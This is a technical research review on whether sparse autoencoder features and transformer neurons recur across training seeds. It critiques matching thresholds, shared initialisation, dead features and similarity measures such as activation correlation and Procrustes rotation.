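Song and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the share of matched pairs with a similarity above 0.7 for their own SAEs. For two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs have a similarity above 0.58. If the mean for those two SAEs is 0.82, the value reported for this configuration, the share above 0.7 must be between about 54% and 83%. The difference between a mean and a count therefore explains only part of the gap from 42%.

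Some of the remainder probably comes from Paulo and Belrose's extra requirement that the encoders agree. Song and colleagues' dictionaries are also half as wide and come from a different place in the model. They tried six sparsity settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. That is a reasonable way to show what is attainable, but it makes 0.82 a poor estimate of what an SAE trained for another purpose would score. A fair comparison between this figure and an interpretable architecture would give the architecture the same opportunity to be tuned for stability.

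A mean over the whole dictionary also hides how much a feature's stability depends on how often it fires. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest features that ever fire have an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, while the most frequent have 0.96. Two SAEs could therefore have equal PW-MCC scores even if only one is reliable for rare concepts. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour needs the score for rare features.

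### What kind of features go missing

Gerasimov and colleagues find that unstable features matter less to the SAE than stable ones. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often respond to surface patterns such as words that start with "Tro". To allow for the difference in frequency, the team switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction, and to the base model's predictions when it ran on the reconstruction.

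The team also found the main directions that the unstable features of one SAE span. These directions described the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as they described those of the first, even though the individual features did not match. This is the evidence that different runs divide up the same regions, rather than scattering unstable features at random.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a small simulation, using artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well.

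In GPT-2 the effect is less clear-cut. The unstable features spread over the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equally large set of stable features. The unstable features therefore occupy about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say their simulation does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

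If many features lie close together, a match above 0.7 might only mean that the second SAE has some direction nearby. *Neighbor Crowding* tested this by correlating feature activations across tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-closest feature in the other SAE. Matched features therefore do seem to be the same feature.

Song and colleagues offer another explanation for missing features, which depends on how the width of the SAE compares with the number of features there are to find. They tested it on artificial data, where that number is known:

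- **Too many entries.** With 160 entries for 80 true features, the best-matching entries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. Several entries can be good versions of the same true feature, and different runs end up with different versions.
- **Too few entries.** With 80 entries for 800 true features, the similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and the agreement between runs to 0.60. There isn't room for everything, so each run finds only part of it, and finds that part less accurately.

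Both can happen in one SAE if common concepts get more entries than they need and rare ones get too few. A low W is therefore not enough to tell whether the SAE is too wide or too narrow, and these two problems have opposite fixes.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the training recipe alone, with its shared text and shared order, could make SAEs agree. They applied the same recipe to a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Across a wide range of similarity thresholds, the stable fraction collapsed and unstable features dominated. These SAEs also shared their data and its order, so the result largely rules out the recipe alone as the cause of agreement. Most of the agreement must come from the structure that training gave the base model. Automatic explanations were a poor guide here, since many features of the untrained model still received high scores for how well a short description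 predicted when they fired. Any stability score needs a null baseline like this control.

### Sharing initial weights by accident

A shared data order probably raises agreement somewhat. Shared initial weights can create agreement where there would otherwise be almost none, and they are easy to share by accident because many training scripts use a default seed. For example, the Gemma Scope SAEs reportedly shared a seed, and someone who downloaded them could have taken them for independent runs.

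If two SAEs have the same shape and the same seed, entry 500 starts out pointing in the same random direction in both. Some of that direction remains in both SAEs unless training erases it completely. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even a slight similarity left over from the shared start is therefore enough for a matching algorithm to pair the two entries. If training hardly moves them, the pair will also pass the 0.7 threshold.

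The study by Borobia and colleagues may contain an example. They asked how SAE features change when a language model is pruned, meaning that some of its weights are set to zero. They matched only 1% to 4% of features between SAEs with different seeds on the same model, but typically 50% to 80% between an SAE on the original model and one on a lightly pruned copy. They conclude that the features survive pruning, since the match rate is far higher than it is between seeds.

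If the seeds were independent, changing the base model should not make two SAEs about twenty times more alike than leaving it unchanged. B can slightly exceed W under a best-match score, as the previous section showed, but that effect is too small to explain this gap. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between original and pruned models. If seed 0 gave both SAEs the same initial weights, much of the apparent survival could come from that shared initialization.

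Starting both SAEs from the same initial weights could explain Borobia and colleagues' most surprising finding, that rare features survived pruning far better than common ones. When one method removed 30% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 15% of the most common fifth. Song and colleagues found the reverse across independent seeds. A feature that rarely fires gets few updates in training, so it should stay closer to where it started and look more stable when both SAEs start from the same place. Borobia and colleagues suggest instead that common features depend on heavily shared weights, which pruning is more likely to damage. Rerunning the comparison with different SAE seeds on the original and pruned models would distinguish between the two explanations.

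A quick way to test for this problem without retraining is to count the matched features that have the same position in both dictionaries. Positions are arbitrary when the initial weights are independent, so the expected count is about one, whatever the dictionary's width. A count in the hundreds means that the SAEs started from the same initial weights.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It prints the positions of three example pairs of matched features, so the test can be applied to those. In two of the pairs, the features have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 entries to choose from, two such matches would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the SAEs very probably shared their initial weights.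 The paper's match rates still show how agreement grows with data, but they are probably higher than independent seeds would give.

### How the settings move the figure

**Training length.** More training makes SAEs agree better. In Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token, the share of an SAE's features that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. Borobia and colleagues' very low agreement between seeds may have a similar cause, since they used only 1.5 million distinct tokens and repeated them many times.

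Reconstruction error is a bad guide to when to stop training. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on 25 million tokens preserved the base model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, although most of their features did not match. Training longer doesn't remove all instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8%. The stable fraction was still rising slowly, so even at that length it depends on when training stopped.

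**Sparsity.** In TopK SAEs, allowing more active features usually lowers stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, the stable fraction fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable fraction rose from 5% to 12%. The SAEs also became more accurate, explaining 90% of the variance in the activations, up from 86%. *Neighbor Crowding* reports a much sharper drop on Pythia 70M, a smaller model, where the stable fraction was 64% at $k$ = 64, 56% at $k$ = 128 and 3.4% at $k$ = 256.

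Dead features, which never fire, account for part of that last drop. At $k$ = 256, 69% of the dictionary was dead. About 16% of the live features were stable, which is still far below the other two settings. Researchers should state whether their percentage includes dead features, since including them here changes the result almost fivefold.

In Song and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs recovered the true features best when $k$, the number of features the SAE keeps active, equalled the true number of active features. Setting $k$ too low was worse than setting it too high. On real models, among the values tried, TopK SAEs were most consistent at $k = 20$ for Pythia 160M and $k = 80$ for Gemma 2 2B, so using the same $k$ for every base model can favor some models over others.

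**Width.** Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they widened the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 entries. The unstable fraction fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, barely changed at layer 10 (3% to 4%), and rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Song and colleagues' two explanations for missing features are consistent with a change in either direction, but they can't be used to predict the direction at a given layer because nobody knows how many features these layers contain.

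**Layer.** In the same results, the unstable fraction in GPT-2 at a width of 16,384 falls from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. In Pythia 160M, by contrast, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

Studies disagree about which activation function makes SAEs more stable across seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with about 62 active features had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, while a TopK SAE with 64 active features had 52% stable and 10% unstable features. The ReLU SAE was less accurate, however, explaining 83% of the variance against 89% for the TopK SAE. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU.

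Dead features probably explain some of this. Song and colleagues report that many features in their ReLU SAEs rarely or never fired, and PW-MCC averages over every feature in the dictionary, including those. A feature that never fires has learned nothing, so it is unlikely to match one in another run. The base models, layers and training lengths also differ between the studies, so it is too early to call either activation function more stable in general.

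### What to equalise and what to report

Two SAE stability figures are comparable only if they use the same matching rule, threshold and treatment of dead features. The SAEs should also have similar reconstruction error, because otherwise one may be more stable only because it reconstructs less accurately. Training should continue until the stability figure stops changing, or the report should show how the figure changes with training.

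In an interpretable architecture, some of these settings are part of the model. For example, Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers also keep only the $k$ largest activations at each location, but changing that $k$ or the number of neurons means training a different model. The best option is to report W over a range of SAE widths and values of $k$, with the reconstruction error for each, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one convenient setting.

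Comparisons could equalise data order but usually don't. Retraining an interpretable model with a new seed often changes both its initial weights and its data order. If the SAEs were all trained on the same data in the same order, they have an advantage in addition to that of a frozen base model. The SAE seed should therefore change whatever the model seed changes.

The table lists what differed between the SAEs in each comparison. Every pair of SAEs shared a base model and a layer, except in the comparison of original and pruned models.

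| Study | What varied | What was fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Initial weights | Text, data order, 32,768 entries, 8 billion tokens | 42% shared by two SAEs; about 35% found in only one of nine |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Initial weights | Text, data order, 131,000 entries | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Initial weights | Text, sampling order, 16,384 entries, $k$ = 64, 1 billion tokens | 52% stable, 10% unstable; average reappearance probability 0.75 |
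| *Neighbor Crowding*, Pythia 70M | Initial weights | Text, data order, 8,192 entries, 1 billion tokens | 64%, 56% and 3.4% stable at $k$ = 64, 128 and 256 |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 160M | Initial weights | Text, 16,384 entries, 500 million tokens, $k$ chosen for the highest score | Mean similarity 0.82 for TopK, 0.47 for ReLU |
| Braun and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Initial weights and text samples | ReLU with L1 penalty, 46,080 entries | Similar features from two seeds, shown as a distribution of similarities |
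| Borobia and colleagues, same model | SAE seed | 1.5 million distinct tokens, $k$ = 64 | 1% to 4% matched |
| Borobia and colleagues, original against pruned model | Weights of the base model | SAE seed, and so probably initial weights | Typically 50% to 80% matched after light pruning |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Amount of training data | Width, sparsity setting and probably initial weights | From 5 to 50 million tokens, matches with the reference rise from 2% to 29% (BatchTopK) and from 28% to 47% (ReLU) |

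## What is known when the whole model is retrained

There seems to be no published measurement of architecture agreement (A) for the neurons of weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues did not compare features across seeds. Sheng and Fu retrained their models, but they compared broad groups of connections instead of neurons. The published SAE figures therefore cannot yet be compared with an equivalent figure for weight-sparse transformers. The best available reference is ordinary transformers, in which about 1% to 5% of neurons recur across seeds.

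### Training and pruning a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues train a transformer much like GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 channels. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the share of weights they keep shrinks over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough to displace another. To stop neurons from dying, they leave each one at least four nonzero weights.

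Training determines which connections remain, so a new seed can change the model's wiring as well as its weights. A neuron in one model may therefore have no counterpart in a model trained from another seed.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model chooses between `.add` and `+=` after a variable name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The pruning masks start from random values, and after mask training a search finds the number of parts that just meets a target error. The result depends heavily on the settings, so a tuning program runs 256 pruning jobs for each model and task.

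The main finding is that the circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Circuit size is not evidence of whether the same features recur when a model is retrained, since two models can each have circuits of 12 parts with no features in common.

Gao and colleagues make one comparison that involves seeds, but it concerns predictions. They measured how hard each token was for different models to predict, and found that the correlation between a sparse and a dense model was about as strong as that between two dense models with different seeds. The same tokens can be hard to predict for two models that use quite different features.

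One anecdote in their paper comes closer. They found a similar circuit for closing strings in a smaller sparse model that they had trained alongside a dense one. The two sparse models differ in more than their seeds, though, and tracking quotation marks would help any model predict Python code. The example shows that one useful feature can recur, but not what share of features would.

There is more evidence about pruning the same model repeatedly. A replication that used short stories instead of code included 100 pruning runs on one model, with different starting masks and data order. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Every pruning prompt paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by finding the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's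 gender.

Many of the 77 runs that reached the target error produced a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, though the full model gets 81% of those cases right. So two circuits from one frozen model can look equally good during pruning and then behave differently on new prompts. If circuits from two retrained models differ, some of the difference may come from pruning.

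### Three seeds of a sparse model

Sheng and Fu trained three models at each of five sparsity levels, all with the same eight-layer design and about 416 million parameters. They extracted circuits from each model and compared the ten highest-scoring items between seeds. The table gives the average Jaccard index for proofs on which both models predicted the next step correctly.

| Weights set to zero | Groups of connections | Attention heads |
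|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Judging by the middle column, moderate sparsity seems to make training more repeatable, but the groups are very coarse. One group, for example, contains the selected first-layer connections that run from the feed-forward block's neurons to its output and belong to parts shared with the circuits for simpler proofs. Two models can both have this group among their top ten even if its neurons respond to entirely different things in each.

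Chance could also explain much of the overlap. If there are only 12 groups to choose from, any two lists of ten must share at least eight, which gives a score of at least 0.67. Sheng and Fu give no chance level for their cross-seed results, but they calculated one for a related test, in which they extracted circuits twice from the same model. The overlap in that test was 0.78 to 0.80 for both the dense model and the 75% sparse one. Random lists scored about 0.6 for the dense model and 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparse one.

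The chance level was therefore about 0.15 higher in the sparse model. Across seeds, the 75% sparse models scored 0.19 higher than the dense ones. If chance levels differ by a similar amount in that comparison, they account for most of the apparent gain in stability.

In the repeated extractions, Sheng and Fu got a more informative score by comparing the full rankings of groups instead of only the top ten. Agreement was 0.86 to 0.88, against about 0.4 for shuffled rankings. Using the same score with a chance level would clearly improve the cross-seed comparison, although it would still not show whether individual neurons recur.

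The even better results in the attention-head column are probably mostly an artefact. Sheng and Fu identify each head by its layer and its number within the layer. Those numbers are as arbitrary as the order of neurons, so there is no reason to expect head 17 to do the same thing in independently trained models. But many heads have equal scores, and Sheng and Fu break ties by list order, which tends to select the same numbers in every model. When they broke ties at random in a comparison of a dense and a 75% sparse model, the overlap fell from 0.67 to 0.03. They did not repeat this check across seeds, where they used the original rule.

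One also cannot infer recurrence from how readable the models are. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that about 15% of the nonzero weights tested in one sparse model, and about 10% in another, have a short description that holds up on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The two sparse models come from different projects and learned from different data (Python code and short stories). Even two seeds of one design could each have 15% readable weights, with the readable weights in one doing entirely different things from those in the other.

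This gap concerns weight-sparse transformers, and other readable designs need to be checked separately. Concept-bottleneck models make predictions through units that training ties to concepts named in advance, so a unit labelled "positive sentiment" will be present after every retraining because the designer specified it. Seed stability is a more open question for designs that let the model choose its own features. Examples include sparse mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and bilinear models, which simplify the feed-forward layers so that their weights are easier to analyse.

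### How many ordinary neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The copies of each size had the same design and training data but different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through all of them and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to every token. For neuron $i$ in the first copy, they then calculated the excess correlation:

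$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ ranges over the other four copies, and $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$. The term $\bar\rho$ is the same correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of copy $m$ with what is roughly a rotation. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match for any neuron will correlate fairly well with it by chance. Subtracting the second term removes this effect and any similarity that doesn't depend on individual neurons.

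Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. For example, if a neuron's best match after mixing has a correlation of 0.2, its average correlation with its real counterparts must be above 0.7. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. These last two models are similar in size, so the threefold difference must come from something else in their design or training. A weight-sparse model therefore needs a dense control with the same architecture and data, since a GPT-2 figure from another project would be a poor baseline.

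Neurons with a good match in one retrained copy tended to have one in every copy. The best and worst of the four correlations differed by only 0.05 on average, and by 0.11 for universal neurons. A few retrained models may therefore be enough for a usable estimate for neurons. SAE features behave differently, at least when the model is frozen: Paulo and Belrose kept finding a few more matches as they added seeds.

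These percentages can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which comes from a frozen base model and a different measure. A low percentage also doesn't mean that the copies of GPT-2 represent different things, because the same information can be present in rotated coordinates.

There is some reason to expect interpretable architectures to do better. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another to medical text, and others to particular letters. These neurons are inactive most of the time but occasionally respond very strongly, as expected of neurons that detect a single concept. Other neurons' responses roughly follow a bell curve. If neurons that represent one concept recur more often, a design that produces more of them might have a higher A.

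But that is still a guess. Gurnee and colleagues showed that recurring neurons tend to be readable, but it doesn't follow that readable neurons tend to recur. Paulo and Belrose's feature for Supreme Court citations was easy to read but had no counterpart in a second SAE.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appear early and become more common as training goes on, especially in deeper layers. Switching them off significantly worsens the model's predictions. More than 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later checkpoints (saved copies from later in training). This figure measures persistence within a run, not stability across seeds. The share of all neurons that recur across seeds is much smaller.

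### Ten runs of the same model

Much of the other evidence comes from PolyPythias, a suite of 50 training runs by van der Wal and colleagues. The models have 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, and each run has 154 checkpoints. The team also released the shuffled data for every seed, so other researchers can see exactly what each run trained on. Extra runs at 160 million parameters change only the initial weights or only the data order.

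Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language model training is largely stable, meaning that measurements such as accuracy have a small standard deviation across seeds. Training could be stable in this sense even if every seed learned different features. Runs with similar accuracy can even give different answers. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, and agreement ended at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

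Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had spikes in their training loss and ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. The statistics of their weights began to diverge from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped.

The runs with seeds 3 and 4 can have a large effect on an average over pairs of models, because 17 of the 45 pairs among the ten models include at least one of them. An average without these runs would better show how closely two successful runs agree, but they should be included when describing what the training procedure produces, since it sometimes fails. Both averages are easy to report. The smaller sizes have no such outliers.

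### Heads that recur while predictions diverge

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. A part of one model might match a part of the other by doing the same job, appearing at the same point in training, sitting in a similar layer, connecting to other parts in similar ways, or having similarly arranged weights. Two parts can match in some of these ways but not others.

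Trott studied when and where previous-token attention heads develop, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. He measured how much of each head's attention went to the token just before the current one in English stories. For the strongest such head in each model, this attention grew almost identically across seeds during training, with an average correlation of 0.99. The growth typically began at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The heads' location varied more; in the 14M model, for example, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

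Trott found much stronger recurrence for attention heads than Gurnee and colleagues found for neurons, but his method makes recurrence easier to find. He chose a simple behaviour that nearly any language model would need, then looked for the head that showed it most. Gurnee and colleagues started with every neuron in a model, useful or not, and looked for its counterpart. Likewise, researchers who retrained Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model and looked only for the quotation-mark detector would probably overestimate how many of the model's features recur. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so his results do not establish that they have the same effect on each model's predictions.

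Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' predictions directly. They used five PolyPythias seeds at each model size and 4,662 tokens of text. For each token, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

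Up to about step 16, the models all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then became much more similar until step 256 as they learned which words are common. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply, though every model was still getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

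Trott's previous-token heads emerge at roughly the same time as this divergence, so all the seeds were developing the same kind of head while their predictions were becoming less alike. A shared mechanism, even one that appears on the same schedule in every run, is therefore weak evidence that the models as a whole have converged.

The trend with size may be somewhat stronger than Fehlauer and colleagues report, because their five seeds include seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410M. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size.

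Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of token. After training, models with different seeds make fairly similar predictions on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they disagree more than they did before training, when they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. Rare features were also the least stable in Song and colleagues' SAEs, so a seed comparison of weight-sparse neurons should report rare features separately.

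## Choosing a similarity measure that works for both methods

Comparing B with A requires a score that applies to both SAE features and neurons, and that still makes sense when the two models have different weights. SAE studies usually use the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which only makes sense when both SAEs are trained on the same frozen model. The best default is to run the same text through both models and correlate the activations of their features or neurons.

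### Why decoder cosine fails across retrained models

Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, the model's main activation vector. In a dense model, rotating this vector and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, so two training runs can represent the same concept in unrelated directions. A decoder cosine of 0.1 between features from two training runs could therefore mean that the features represent different concepts, or the same concept in different coordinates.

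Neurons are easier to compare. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), any rotation of a small transformer's residual stream leaves its function intact, but feed-forward neurons can only be reordered and rescaled. This is because a feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to each neuron separately, and a rotation would mix the neurons first. Matching neurons by correlation accounts for both changes, since matching corrects for order and correlation doesn't depend on scale.

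The channels of a weight-sparse transformer are entries of its residual stream. Rotating them would fill in the zero weights, but reordering them or flipping their signs would not. For example, the channel that distinguishes double from single quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' model could just as well have the opposite sign in a retrained model. A similarity score for channels should therefore use the absolute value of the correlation.

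### Correlating activations on the same text

Let $a_{it}$ be the activation of feature $i$ in the first run on token $t$, and $b_{jt}$ the activation of feature $j$ in the second run on the same token. Their correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{it}-\bar a_i)(b_{jt}-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{it}-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{jt}-\bar b_j)^2}}$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_j$ are averages over tokens. The sums run over tokens, so it makes no difference which coordinates either model uses. One then pairs the features one-to-one, as with cosines, and averages the correlations of the pairs.

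Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation for neurons starts from the same quantity. Lan and colleagues applied it to SAEs in 2024, pairing features of different language models by the correlation between their activations. Wang, Ge and colleagues used SAE features to compare a transformer with Mamba, a language model of a different design, and found most features similar. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) rate this kind of matching less highly, reporting that it pairs only a minority of features. The number of features that count as paired depends on the cut-off, so it is better to publish the whole distribution of correlations.

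Comparing rare features reliably takes a lot of text. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires only ten times in a million. If two such features fire together on one token by chance, their correlation is already about 0.1, and among 10,000 equally rare candidates, about one should match a given feature this way. Requiring a minimum of around 100 firings per feature avoids most of these chance matches. The report should then give the share of features that fell below the minimum, because an SAE with many rare features would otherwise look better than it is.

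Both methods should use the same text, and neither the base models nor the SAEs should have seen it in training. The search for a partner should also span the same portion of the model for both methods. An SAE study usually looks at one layer, while a study of neurons may search the whole model, which gives each neuron many more chances of a good match.

### Rotating one model into the other's coordinates

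Cosine similarity becomes usable again if one first finds the rotation between the two models. The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes. Run $n$ tokens through both models, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the $n \times d$ tables of their activations, with the average of each column subtracted. We want the rotation $R$ that makes $\|XR - Y\|^2$ smallest. Expanding the square gives

$$\|XR-Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y)$$

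because a rotation leaves the length of $X$ unchanged. Only the last term depends on $R$, so we need to make the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes $X^\top Y$ as $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_i \ge 0$. The trace is then $\sum_i s_i z_{ii}$, where $Z = V^\top R^\top U$ is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the best choice is $Z = I$, which gives

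$$R = UV^\top$$

$R$ can include a reflection as well as a rotation, which is harmless here. A decoder direction $v$ from the first model becomes $R^\top v$ in the second model's coordinates, and one can compare it with the second dictionary in the usual way.

One should fit $R$ on one set of tokens and compute the scores on another. In 512 dimensions, a rotation has 130,816 free parameters. With only a few dozen tokens, some rotation will align two unrelated sets of random vectors almost perfectly, because a few random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular to one another. A high score on the tokens used to fit $R$ would then not be evidence of similarity. Fitting on more tokens reduces this overfitting, but measuring how much remains requires separate tokens.

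Both methods should also use the alignment. Fitting a rotation is an extra round of optimisation, so applying it only to the SAEs would favour them for reasons unrelated to stability. It can also be applied to neurons, because a neuron's output weights form a direction in the residual stream, much like a decoder direction. For channels, the cosine after rotation between channel $i$ of one model and channel $j$ of the other is the entry $R_{ij}$ of the rotation matrix. If the channels recur, every row of $R$ should have one entry close to 1 or −1 and the rest close to 0.

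McCann made a related check on dense Pythia models and found that $R$ was only about 7% closer to the nearest reordering of the channels than to the identity, which is what a random rotation would give. In a weight-sparse transformer, where individual channels are supposed to be interpretable, the same check would take little compute and would be a good first test of whether the same channels recur across seeds.

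### Using one model's SAE on another model

Another measure is how well an SAE trained on one model reconstructs the activations of another. The score is the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

McCann did this with nine seeds of Pythia 70M and with a transformer of about 104,000 parameters trained to track nested brackets. The SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty and had eight times as many dictionary entries as the activations had dimensions, which gave 4,096 entries for Pythia. The table gives ranges over points in the residual stream. It leaves out the bracket model's input, where the runs shared weights.

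| Score between seeds | Bracket model | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | Negative everywhere | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Activation correlation, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Activation correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Without rotation, the transferred SAE does worse than predicting the average in Pythia's layers from about the second onwards. Rotating with a single matrix multiplication brings explained variance back to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are "universal up to rotation".

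The failure is good evidence that retrained models use different coordinates, but the recovery is much weaker evidence that they share features. McCann also fed the bracket model's SAE random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance, even though such noise has no features. A sibling model's rotated activations could therefore score almost as well as they did by matching little more than the covariance. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia.

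Delisle and Tan (2026) describe a further weakness of explained variance in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Language models produce a few extremely large activation values on certain tokens, so a single direction can account for most of the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, including Pythia 70M, that direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. One of their SAEs, for Qwen 2.5 7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. If the main direction holds 90% of the variance, an SAE that captures only that direction scores 0.90, and a Procrustes fit will align that direction before any other. A transfer score should therefore come with a second score for the variance outside the main direction.

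The last row of the table is more informative about individual features. McCann ran one SAE on both models and correlated each feature's activations on one model with its activations on the other. After rotation, the average correlation on Pythia was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So the same pairs of models that look almost identical by explained variance look only moderately similar when compared by whether each feature fires on the same tokens.

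McCann also argues that the rotations between Pythia seeds are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones, and in a post on the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, asks readers to scrutinise this claim above all. Two of the tests behind it are weak. One measures the distance of $R$ from the identity matrix, which averages 31.99, where a random rotation would give 32. The other compares the angles of $R$'s eigenvalues with those of a random rotation. A matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place would pass both, and only the separate check against reorderings rules it out. For choosing a measure, though, it is enough that the rotation is large.

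### Decoder cosines that are too high

One of McCann's results doesn't fit with the others. The paper also trains a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and compares decoder directions without any rotation. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features have a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the cosine of the best match averages between 0.91 and 0.93.

If the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, such values should be impossible. The best cosine between a given direction and $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly

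$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

With 4,096 entries and 512 dimensions, the formula gives 0.18, which is slightly high. A closer approximation gives 0.16. McCann's figure is about five times that.

McCann explains this by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to rebuild the activations, so its directions must be in the same coordinates as the activations. A random rotation that separates the activations of two models also separates their decoders. Taken at face value, the high raw cosines would count against shared features, because two dictionaries that agree before a random rotation can agree only at chance level after it. McCann doesn't report the cosines after rotation, which would settle the question.

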